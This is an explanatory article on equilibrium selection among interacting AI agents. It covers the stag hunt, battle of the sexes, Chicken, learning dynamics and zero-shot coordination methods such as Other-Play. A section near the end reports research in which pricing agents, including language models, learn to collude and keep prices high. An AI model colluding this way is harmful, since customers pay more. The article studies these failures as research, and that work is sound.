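# Coordination and equilibrium selection among interacting AI agents

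## Why good agents can still reach a bad outcome

Equilibrium selection is the question of which stable outcome a group of decision-makers reaches when several are possible. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It has become a practical question for AI because companies and individuals now delegate bargaining, buying, scheduling and driving to software agents, which interact with agents that other people built. Two agents can both be competent and pursue exactly what their owners want, yet still reach a result that both owners would have preferred to avoid.

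A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan of action; if each player makes only one choice, the strategy is that choice. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, including any concern it has for the other players' welfare. Players may also randomise, and a strategy that puts probabilities on several options is called a mixed strategy. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the highest expected payoff given what the others are doing. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

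*Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) sets out a standard argument for Nash equilibrium. Suppose a correct theory of rational play exists and all the players know it. If a player's predicted strategy were not a best response, the player would abandon it and the theory would be false. So the theory must predict a Nash equilibrium. This argument assumes that the theory makes a single prediction. Many games have several equilibria that pass this test equally well, and in those games a player who knows only that everyone is rational still does not know what to do. Three small games show different forms of this problem.

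### The stag hunt

Two hunters each decide separately whether to hunt a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first hunter's payoff.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is an equilibrium too, since a hunter who switches alone drops from 2 to 0. Everyone prefers the stag. But suppose a hunter thinks the other will go for stag with probability p. Stag then earns 4p on average, and hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Stag is the better choice only if p is above 2/3. A hunter who is 60 per cent confident in the other should take the hare. (At exactly 2/3 both options pay the same, which gives a third,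 mixed equilibrium worth 8/3 to each.)

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, whose 1988 book tried to pick a single solution for every game, named the two competing considerations. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, as stag does here. An equilibrium is risk dominant, roughly, if its strategies are the better choices for players unsure what the other will do. For two players with two options, the test is to multiply what each player would lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium; the one with the larger product is risk dominant. The losses are 1 and 1 at stag, with product 1, and 2 and 2 at hare, with product 4, so hare is risk dominant. Because the game is symmetric, a quicker check gives the same answer. Against an opponent equally likely to choose either option, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5.

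Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, arguing that rational players can count on each other's collective rationality. This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. Van Damme found the arguments for the ranking not fully convincing, and Harsanyi himself gave it up in 1995. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) offer a bet as a test of intuition. A person who accepts the bet wins $10,000 if a stranger also accepts it and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both people do best if both accept, but accepting makes sense only for someone who is more than 90 per cent sure that the other will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

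The same two economists also developed a more formal argument for hare. Suppose hare pays x when both hunt it and x + 1 to a hunter who takes it alone, while stag still pays 4 or 0. The game above is the case x = 2. Now let each hunter observe x with a tiny error. A hunter who sees a value clearly above 3 takes the hare whatever the other does. One who sees a value just under 3 knows there is about an even chance that the other has seen a higher value and taken the hare, so hare is best there too. The same reasoning then applies to lower and lower values until x = 1.5, where stag and hare have equal expected payoffs (2 and x + ½) if the other hunter is equally likely to choose either. A matching argument that starts from values below 0 shows that stag is best up to the same point. Since 2 is above 1.5, both hunters take the hare, however small the error, even though each is nearly certain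 that the other knows the stag is better.

The result holds only if both hunters are estimating the same quantity. Van Damme and Carlsson show that hunting stag can remain an equilibrium if each hunter instead has a small private chance of finding an especially good hare. They also show that measures of riskiness no longer agree when there are more than two hunters. By Harsanyi and Selten's measure, if catching the stag requires every hunter, hunting even a very poor hare becomes risk dominant once the group is large enough.

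### Battle of the sexes

Players in the stag hunt agree on which equilibrium is best, but players in the battle of the sexes want to coordinate and disagree about which option to choose. For example, two agents might need a common file format or meeting place, with each owner favouring a different one.

| | Second picks A | Second picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First picks A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First picks B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

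Matching on A and matching on B are both equilibria. Payoff dominance does not select between them because each agent prefers a different one. Risk dominance does not either, because the losses from deviating are 3 and 1 at both equilibria, so the products of those losses are equal.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent picks its own favourite with probability 3/4. The second agent is indifferent between A and B when the first picks A with a probability q such that q = 3(1 − q), which gives q = 3/4, and the same holds for the first agent by symmetry. They match with probability (3/4 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 3/4) = 3/8, and each expects a payoff of 3/4. That is less than the 1 an agent gets from conceding outright, and less than the 1 each would average if both tossed fair coins.

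This bad equilibrium can be defended as the rational one. Harsanyi and Selten required the solution to depend only on the mathematical structure of the game, and van Damme points out that a symmetric game must then have a symmetric solution. In the battle of the sexes, only the mixed equilibrium is symmetric, so players who use only the payoffs to choose will miss each other five times in eight.

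Language models do slightly better than 3/8. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six classic games, with the same model on both sides. In the 141 battle-of-the-sexes scenarios, the two sides picked the same option 47 per cent of the time overall, ranging from 23 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 68 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. The payoffs varied between scenarios, so 3/8 is only a rough comparison, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

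### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, like two drivers heading toward each other or two agents claiming the same scarce resource.

| | Second yields | Second insists |
|---|---|---|
| First yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| First insists | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other yields. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either player could insist and get 3 instead of 2. If the other player insists with probability r, insisting earns 3(1 − r) on average and yielding earns r + 2(1 − r). These are equal at r = 1/2, so in the mixed equilibrium each player insists half the time, both insist a quarter of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5.

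Colliding a quarter of the time is bad, but two players can collide every time even if each plays an equilibrium strategy. Insisting is one player's strategy in an equilibrium where the other yields, and each player prefers the equilibrium in which it insists. If each acts on the equilibrium it prefers, both insist and they always collide.

### Agents as moves in a larger game

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, moved the problem from the agents to the developers who deploy them. Clifton wrote the post at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. In the model, each developer, or principal, moves by deploying a learning agent that acts for it from then on. A principal's payoff is its agent's long-run earnings, which depend on the other agents deployed. The agents are in equilibrium if no principal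 would have gained by deploying a different design, given the others' designs. Clifton assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its principal values, so misalignment cannot be the cause of a bad outcome.

Things go wrong anyway. Suppose two companies separately train populations of agents until each population settles into a stable way of playing that is fair by some reasonable standard. Each company tests its agents against one another and sees good results. Then the populations meet, and they turn out to have settled on different equilibria. Earlier work on AI systems that cooperate with people had traced similar failures to human partners who do not play equilibrium strategies. Clifton's point is that both sides can play equilibrium strategies flawlessly and still do arbitrarily badly, so testing an agent without its future counterparts cannot establish that it will behave safely.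 (The post pairs this with a second problem, agents that start from different beliefs about each other's private information.)

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its payoff even if the opponent deviates. A developer can therefore train an agent for such a game in private and deploy it against any opponent. That guarantee no longer holds when both players can gain, so someone whose picture of game-playing AI comes from chess can easily miss that good agents may still reach a bad outcome.

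The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues against counting on sufficiently intelligent agents to settle on an equilibrium when they meet. Any rule for choosing among equilibria favours one side, so agents who disagree about the equilibrium can also disagree about the rule, and then about how to choose a rule. Good values do not remove the difficulty either, because two agents who both want to avoid a disaster can each still want the other to back down. In 1962 the American and Soviet governments would both have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and they came close to one.

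Agents may still coordinate despite this regress. People who prefer different concerts usually end up at the same one, and the article grants that many advanced agents may be reasonable enough to deliberate their way to a common standard. But it argues that nobody has guaranteed this. It also suggests that developers are better placed to settle the matter now than their agents will be later, because developers cannot yet tell which arrangement would favour whom. That ignorance makes their problem more like choosing which side of the road to drive on. They could agree on compatible training, or build one joint system and avoid the encounter.

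In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which betrayal gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, and the developer's identity predicted cooperation better than model size did. The models were much closer together on coordination games, with success rates between 62 and 85 per cent. Cobben and colleagues found that pairing different models lowered the rate of socially best outcomes by 6 points on average compared with pairing a model with itself. This drop is modest, and some of it must come from games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperative model loses to a selfish one, rather than from models aiming for different equilibria.

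### Why repetition makes it worse

Agents that interact repeatedly can settle into stable behavior, but repetition also creates a vast number of new equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if patient enough players repeat a game endlessly, almost any average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as the game can produce them and each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

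In a repeated game, the threat of punishment can sustain many different outcomes. For example, two players in repeated Chicken might both follow the plan "yield every round, but if the other ever insists, insist forever". A player who breaks the plan gets 3 instead of 2 for one round. The other player then insists forever, and the best reply is to yield for 1 a round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, following the plan is worth 2/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so neither player gains by breaking it when δ is at least 1/2. Similar threats can support taking turns, or one player insisting nine times in ten. In this game they can support any pair of average payoffs in which each player gets more than 1 and the two together get no more than 4. That includes averages of 1.1 each, even though both players could get 2.

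Suppose two agents have different plans. Agent X insists in odd rounds and yields in even ones, expecting Y to do the opposite. Agent Y yields every round and expects X to do the same. Each plan is fair, gives both agents an average payoff of 2 if both follow it, and punishes a breach by insisting forever. In round one, X insists and Y yields. Y treats this as a breach and starts punishing. In round two, Y insists and X yields, which is what X's plan calls for. In round three, both insist, so X also registers a breach. From then on both insist and get nothing, even though each has followed its own equilibrium strategy throughout.

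Clifton uses an asymmetric version of Chicken in which it is unclear what counts as fair. Taking turns gives one player an average payoff of 1.75 and the other 0.5, while equal payoffs would require twelve rounds of one outcome for every seven of the other. A developer could defend either arrangement as fair. If two developers chose differently, their agents would punish each other for following a different standard of fairness.

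### Failing to coordinate and wanting different things

Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cooperation failure. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to cooperate. Conflict, a term they use broadly, occurs whenever agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other.

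In one driving experiment, researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, which have drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull to the left. Although both models had the goal of letting the vehicle through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. The experiment shows that agents can block a road even when their interests don't conflict. It doesn't measure how often this will happen, because the models are old and the researchers made them incompatible on purpose.

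The stag hunt is close to a pure coordination problem. Its players do not have identical payoffs, but they agree on the best outcome, and only doubt about each other keeps them from it. The battle of the sexes combines coordination with conflict, because both players want to match but disagree over who gets the payoff of 3 and who gets the 1. Chicken involves still more conflict, because each player gains from convincing the other that it will never yield. The distinction matters for forecasting. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect these improvements to reduce conflict in the same way, because more capable agents may also be better at pursuing their own interests against others.

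### Three meanings of "safe"

Van Damme and Carlsson call hare the safe strategy, meaning safe for the hunter who chooses it, because it guarantees that hunter at least 2 in the game above. Cobben and colleagues, writing about AI safety, use the stag hunt to represent the adoption of safe practices. They score a model by whether it picks the action that maximises the players' total payoff, which is stag, so a model that chooses hare to protect its own payoff fails. The 15 models reached the best outcome in 57 per cent of stag hunts on average, and individual models ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

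In Chicken, yielding happens to fit both meanings. It guarantees a player at least 1, and both yielding is good for the pair, which may be part of why the models did so in 77 per cent of cases. But how good an outcome is for the players depends on the measure. The total payoff is 4 whether both players yield or only one does, while the worse-off player gets 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Cobben and colleagues report the same tie in total payoff in many of their Chicken scenarios.

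Agents can also cooperate successfully at the expense of people outside the game. Hammond and colleagues classify cooperation that the rest of us do not want separately, as collusion, and markets are their standard example. If two sellers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, they reach the outcome that is best for both sellers, but customers pay more. This would count as a success if we scored it by adding up the two sellers' payoffs.

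## Which equilibrium learning leads to

Agents that learn by trial and error take an action more often when it has brought high rewards and less often when it has brought low ones. The group ends up wherever these adjustments stop, without any agent having compared the equilibria and picked one. The stopping point depends on where the agents began. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given learning process ends at that equilibrium.

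### Basins in the stag hunt

Against a partner who hunts stag with probability p, stag's average advantage over hare is 3p − 2, which is positive only when p is above 2/3. Suppose two learners both begin by hunting stag 60 per cent of the time. Each earns an average of 2.4 from stag and 2.6 from hare, so each shifts a little toward hare. Each shift widens hare's advantage for the other learner, and both end up hunting hare every time. The same happens whenever both learners start below 2/3. If both start above 2/3, the same feedback leads them to hunt stag every time.

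If one learner starts above 2/3 and the other below, the result depends on how they learn. Under gradient ascent, one of the simplest rules, each learner changes its probability of hunting stag in proportion to stag's current advantage. If the two probabilities are x and y, their sum changes in proportion to (3y − 2) + (3x − 2), so it grows if it starts above 4/3 and shrinks if it starts below. Pairs that start above 4/3 reach stag. If every starting pair is equally likely, only 2/9 of pairs do so, and the other 78 per cent learn the outcome that both learners like less.

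Changing the learning rule can change which equilibrium learners reach from a given starting point, even if the payoffs stay the same. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) compared ordinary gradient learning with a modified rule that rescales each learner's adjustments, using a version of the stag hunt. Under the ordinary rule, learners reached stag from 36 of 81 starting points and hare from the other 45. Under the modified rule, they reached stag from all 81. Both hunting hare is still an equilibrium under the modified rule, but learners near it move away from it.

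### What rare mistakes do in the long run

The basin a group starts in determines where it ends up if nothing disturbs it. But learning agents make some choices at random, either by mistake or because their designers want them to explore, and enough random choices at once can push a group from one basin into another. Two papers from 1993 analyze what happens if agents keep making random choices forever.

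Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modelled a finite population in which successful strategies spread while players occasionally switch at random. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), different players play the game over time, each choosing the best reply to an incomplete record of earlier play but occasionally making a mistake. Economists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero. Kandori and colleagues proved that in a symmetric game with two options, where matching on either option is an equilibrium and deviating alone always makes a player worse off, the long-run outcome is the risk-dominant equilibrium. Young's model leads to the same outcome in games between two players with two options each.

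The proof works by counting the mistakes needed to move the population from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose 30 hunters each play against all the others. If everyone hunts stag, about ten hunters have to err at once before hare becomes the better choice for the rest, and if everyone hunts hare, about twenty have to err at once before stag does. When each hunter errs independently with a small probability ε, the first event has a probability of roughly ε¹⁰ and the second roughly ε²⁰. As ε shrinks, the second becomes vanishingly rare compared with the first, so the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

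Mistakes can also favour the better equilibrium. Kandori and colleagues showed that the population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium if both options have the same worst-case payoff. The stag hunt doesn't meet this condition, because the worst case is 0 for stag and 2 for hare. If a lone hare hunter earned 0 instead of 3, both worst cases would be 0. Stag would then be the better choice whenever p is above 1/3, and the population would settle on stag. The payoffs at both equilibria would be unchanged, so what agents earn when coordination fails can determine which equilibrium they reach.

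Two objections limit how far these theorems apply to real agents. The first, which Glenn Ellison raised in 1993, is about time. If each of the 30 hunters errs 1 per cent of the time, ten or more err in the same round about once in four trillion rounds. A population that starts at stag will therefore stay there for as long as anyone cares to watch, and its starting point still decides the outcome. (The wait can be much shorter if the population can move through a series of nearby states, as *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) points out.)

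The other objection is that the outcome depends on how likely each mistake is. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that suitable error rates can make any stable state of the mistake-free process the one selected in the long run. If the hunters err with probability ε at hare but only ε³ at stag, leaving stag has a probability of about ε³⁰, making it rarer than leaving hare, so stag is selected. Developers choose how much their agents explore and usually reduce it during training, so the agents may not have the uniform error rates that the 1993 results require.

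Many training methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices somewhat random. *DICE* (2026), a method for coordinating language-model agents, uses this bonus to leave only one equilibrium. In a small coordination game, three equilibria were reduced to one when the bonus's weight rose above about 0.261.

The same thing happens in the stag hunt. In a standard formula, each agent hunts stag with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(3p − 2)/T)), where p is the probability that the other agent hunts stag and a higher T means more randomness. Once T passes about 0.32, only one equilibrium remains, and just above that value both agents in it hunt hare more than 99 per cent of the time. So a developer who adds randomness to make the outcome predictable may get the worse outcome.

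### Changing what the learners value

A developer can also change the payoffs that an agent learns from. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) gave an agent a weight α on its partner's reward and 1 − α on its own. They proved that the basin of attraction of the stag equilibrium grows as either player's α grows. This early work used small learning agents, but the proof doesn't depend on the agent's size.

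An agent with α = 1/2 values each outcome at the average of the two payoffs. In the stag hunt above, both hunting stag is still worth 4 to it and both hunting hare is still worth 2, but a mismatch is now worth 1.5 whichever role it has. Stag earns it 4p + 1.5(1 − p) and hare earns it 1.5p + 2(1 − p), so it needs to be only 1/6 sure of its partner rather than 2/3. Under the gradient rule described earlier, making one of the two agents prosocial in this way raises the share of starting points that lead to stag from 22 per cent to 65 per cent. Making both prosocial raises it to 94 per cent. The selfish partner doesn't have to change its goals, since it learns to hunt stag once the prosocial agent does so often enough. (At α = 2/3 or more, the agent prefers stag whatever its partner does.)

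Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments mostly agreed with the theory in simple settings. In a two-player stag hunt where foraging always had a payoff of 1 and hunting together had a payoff of 2, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. With five agents on a star-shaped network, making only the central one prosocial greatly raised the chance of a good outcome. On a network where every agent played every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In another five-player game, where a project's success depended on whoever put in the least effort, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

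They also built a stag hunt on a 5 × 5 grid in which the stag chases the nearest agent. One prosocial agent helped little in this game. Early in training agents move at random, so the agent being chased tends to run into the stag alone, loses points, and learns to avoid stags before ever hunting one successfully. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, because they rarely stepped on it together by accident. The good outcome was an equilibrium in all these games, but the agents had to reach it by chance before they could learn it.

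A prosocial agent loses out if its partner doesn't adapt, and a selfish partner can exploit it in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

An agent's attitude to risk can matter as much as its attitude to its partner. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) placed two agents on a 9 × 9 grid with hares near their starting points and stags in the corners. Each agent picks up a hare or a stag and then meets its partner. The payoffs are those of the stag hunt above, except that a lone hare hunter earns 2 instead of 3, so a risk-neutral agent needs only a 1/2 chance that its partner will hunt stag to be willing to do the same. The payoffs alone make neither equilibrium risk dominant by Harsanyi and Selten's test, although Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues call hare the risk-dominant outcome.

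Risk aversion can shift this balance. Gonzales and colleagues use a standard formula that values an uncertain payoff at −(1/τ) ln E[e^(−τ × payoff)], where E is the average and a higher τ puts more weight on bad outcomes. For these payoffs, an agent should hunt stag only if its confidence in the partner is above 1/(1 + e^(−2τ)). This threshold rises from close to 50 per cent when τ is near zero to 88 per cent when τ is 1.

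The experiments support the general idea, but they use τ in the opposite direction from the formula, so agents with low τ are the risk-averse ones. Agents with τ at 0.05 or below settled on hare, for a combined return of about 20 per episode, and agents with τ at 0.5 or above settled on stag, for about 60. Applying the formula's definition to these results would lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that risk aversion leads to stag.

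Gonzales and colleagues then disturbed the trained pairs by sometimes replacing the partner's move with a fixed one, such as always walking in the same direction. As disturbances became more frequent, the stag pairs lost much of their return, while the hare pairs kept most of theirs. Hare looks better than it is in this comparison because the study measures each pair against its own undisturbed return. A stag pair that starts at 60 can lose two-thirds of that before it earns as little as an undisturbed hare pair. The result also comes from a single training run per setting, and the researchers tested agents with unfamiliar partners only in a cooking game, not in the stag hunt.

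### Agents that form beliefs

The learners described so far adjust their behaviour without modelling the other player. A more sophisticated agent could start with a range of hypotheses about the other's strategy, update their probabilities as it watches the other play, and choose its best response. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such agents come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Their main condition is that the agents' initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent gives positive probability to everything that can actually happen.

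This condition is hard to meet. John Nachbar showed that an agent often cannot both keep a grain of truth and respond optimally after every possible history of play. The other player is also learning and optimising, and the resulting strategies can fall outside the set that the first agent can learn. Thomas Norman later showed that many games avoid this problem if agents only need to predict and respond well along the path that play actually takes.

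*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends this line of work to language models. Language models don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, so Kang models them as posterior samplers. A posterior sampler picks one hypothesis about its opponent at random, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each, and plays the best response to that hypothesis. By its own estimate, it loses at most a share of the payoff range equal to the probability that two such draws would differ. An agent that puts 90 per cent on one hypothesis and 10 per cent on another loses at most 18 per cent of the range, and the loss shrinks as evidence comes in.

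Kang proves that, under several assumptions, play between such agents eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. Each agent considers a finite set of possible opponent strategies, which includes the opponent's true strategy. Watching the opponent play must eventually rule out every hypothesis that would call for different behaviour. At least one player must also have an action that earns it as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent, even after the others respond to that action in their own interest. The stag hunt, the battle of the sexes and Chicken meet this last condition, but rock-paper-scissors does not.

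For agents from different developers, the hardest assumption to accept is that they have a menu of strategies to choose from. In Kang's experiments, copies of the open model Qwen 3.5-27B played one another in five repeated games, choosing from short menus that Kang had designed so that the agents could rule out wrong hypotheses by observation. The results matched the theory. An agent that meets a stranger has no such menu, and the stranger's strategy may depend on training that the agent knows nothing about.

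Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the agents approach some equilibrium. In the repeated stag hunt, hunting stag forever and hunting hare forever are both equilibria, and the agents' initial beliefs can decide which one they approach. In repeated Chicken, the theorem rules out two agents colliding forever as they punish each other for following different plans, because an agent that has learned that the other will always insist does better by yielding. But it doesn't determine which agent yields. Kang counts a failure to reach equilibrium as the "game-theoretic failure" of the title, so two agents that hunt hare forever have avoided failure in this sense.

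### A run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares trial-and-error learners with language models on the same coordination problem. A mutual fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom must decide whether to redeem their shares now for a payment of 1 or stay invested. Staying pays 2θ if nobody redeems, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the fund's investments are doing. Each redemption lowers that payoff, because the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to raise 1 in cash. Whatever the others do, redeeming is best when θ is below 0.5, and staying is best when it is above about 0.77. In between, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria, so the investors face a 30-player stag hunt in which staying corresponds to hunting the stag.

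The trial-and-error investors used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff in each situation and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After 500,000 rounds of training, they all redeemed when θ was below about 0.558 and all stayed when it was above. That threshold is where staying becomes worthwhile for an investor who expects every other investor to decide by coin toss. By the same test, hare is risk dominant in the two-player stag hunt. At θ = 0.55, the Q-learners all redeemed and received 1 each, although each would have received 1.1 if they had all stayed.

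The language-model investors were 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, with identical instructions and minimal randomness. They agreed when θ was very low or very high but split in the middle range. Their written reasoning shows that, despite the identical setup, they formed different expectations of what the others would do. Those that expected everyone to find the better outcome stayed, while those that redeemed expected caution or thought the others equally likely to stay or leave. When Anand and colleagues removed the references to investment from the instructions, more copies expected the better outcome and fewer redeemed.

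Anand and colleagues then changed the fund so that staying paid the full return with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor that cares only about averages should act no differently, and the language models' behaviour hardly changed. The Q-learners, however, began redeeming even at values of θ where staying was better whatever the others did, up to about 0.85. This happened because each new result counts for 10 per cent of a Q-learner's estimate, so a default cuts the estimated value of staying by a tenth. At θ = 0.8, the true value of staying is 1.6 if everyone stays, but five defaults in a row lower the estimate below the sure payment of 1 for redeeming. The Q-learner then redeems, and because it explores less as training goes on, it seldom corrects the estimate.

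In a third version, each investor saw only a slightly inaccurate private reading of θ. This is the setting of van Damme and Carlsson's argument for hare, in which small private errors leave only one equilibrium. For this fund, the argument implies that investors should redeem when their reading is below about 0.57. The language models now coordinated closely around this threshold, and in the case that Anand and colleagues examined in detail, all 30 expected the others to follow a cutoff rule. Many of them recognised the problem as a standard one in economic theory, so their agreement may be partly due to training on the same literature. The noisier readings made the Q-learners redeem more than the theory predicts.

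### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

When pricing agents collude, they harm their customers, whereas the wrong equilibrium in the stag hunt and the fund harms the learners themselves. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning sellers set prices repeatedly in a simulated market, and the sellers reliably learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Sara Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that language models setting prices do the same. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite research on German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing began in 2017, that associates its adoption with higher margins where there are few competitors.

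Basins of attraction help explain why this can happen so easily. Suppose two sellers earn 3 each per round if both charge a high price and 1 each if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. In a single round, charging the low price always earns more. But in a repeated market a seller can use the grim trigger strategy, which charges the high price until the other seller undercuts it, then charges the low price forever. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, two grim-trigger sellers average 3 per round. A grim-trigger seller facing one that always charges the low price averages 0.9, while the other averages 1.3. Two sellers that always charge the low price average 1.

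The choice between these two strategies is a stag hunt, but with a much lower threshold. A seller does better with grim trigger if it sees more than about a 6 per cent chance that the other seller is using it, because being undercut once costs little compared with what many rounds of high prices earn. Collusion is both payoff dominant and risk dominant, so the same forces that push hunters toward hare push these sellers toward high prices.

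Real learners have to discover grim trigger before they can settle on it. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analysed a simplified learning process in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as this pricing game. For an intermediate range of patience, learning led to grim trigger from between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting points, depending on the payoffs and on how the agents learned. When agents are patient enough and explore little enough, updating estimates gradually can make this share larger than replacing them with each new result.

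Too little exploration may also affect which equilibrium agents learn. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who suggest that pricing algorithms collude because they stop experimenting too early, and that forcing them to keep exploring moves prices back toward the competitive level. In a study of trading algorithms by Winston Dou and colleagues, random losses taught the algorithms to avoid aggressive trades, and they never tried those trades often enough to correct the mistake. The fund's Q-learners gave up on staying invested in a similar way, but their mistake lost them money, while the trading algorithms' mistake kept competition low and profits high. Anand and colleagues expect constant exploration to correct the fund investors' estimates too, but doubt that anyone would pay for it, because every experiment with real money has a cost. Sellers have even less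 reason to explore more, since doing so would lower their profits.

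## Coordinating without messages: conventions and focal points

Most of the learners described so far trained with the partners they later played with, but agents from different developers don't have that advantage. Researchers therefore distinguish self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, from cross-play, in which it plays with agents from other training runs or other developers. An agent can do perfectly in self-play and still do very badly in cross-play.

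Two agents each pick left or right, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Neither label is better, so a training run settles on whichever one happened to succeed more often early on. From then on the agent always matches its own copies and scores 1 in self-play. Now pair agents from two separate runs. They are equally likely to have learned left and left, left and right, right and left, or right and right. In two of these four cases they miss each other every time, so half of all pairings fail and the average cross-play score is 1/2. With ten labels it would be 1/10. Longer training wouldn't help, because each agent already follows its own convention flawlessly. (A convention, in this sense, is one of several possible equilibria that the members of a group expect one another to play.)

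### Shuffling the labels

The same thing happens in much richer games, such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by playing cards of five colours in the right order. They can spend hints to tell a partner which of its cards have a certain colour or number, and partners can easily develop private codes for these hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe an agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another training run read it as "play your second card". They trained twelve agents by one leading method, varying only the random seed and the shape of the neural network. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

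Zero-shot coordination is the problem of cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without time to adapt to it. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, modifies self-play by shuffling the colours separately for each agent before each training game, so that one agent's blue may be the other's red. Each agent sees and acts in its own relabelled version of the game. If an agent uses "blue" as a code for "discard", the colour its partner sees varies from game to game, and the code earns nothing. A strategy keeps its score only if it works however the partner's colours are labelled.

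Self-play maximizes the expected score J(π₁, π₂) over pairs of strategies. Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ ranges over all the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, any permutation of the colours is a symmetry.

Agents that avoid arbitrary choices can do better by choosing an option with a lower maximum score. Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, since matching there scores the most. But nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so strangers who aim for them match one time in nine and average about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is unique, so two Other-Play agents both pull it. They would do so even if it were worth 0.2, since that is still more than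 0.11. Payoff dominance favours the equilibria on the other nine levers, which would give both players more, but the agents do better by avoiding them.

Other-Play is a training procedure based on a requirement much like Harsanyi and Selten's, that only a game's structure should matter. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses it, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too, and that no other stable pair of training methods scores higher. The proof assumes that the designers share no labels. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that when two incompatible strategies score equally well under the shuffle, separate training runs can still settle on different ones.

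In Hanabi, adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93. Without Other-Play, training agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable gave a cross-play score of 17.65, and combining the two methods gave 22.07. Other-Play shuffles the colours, which only removes codes that depend on a particular colour. One Other-Play agent learned to treat a hint of any colour as "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are shuffled.

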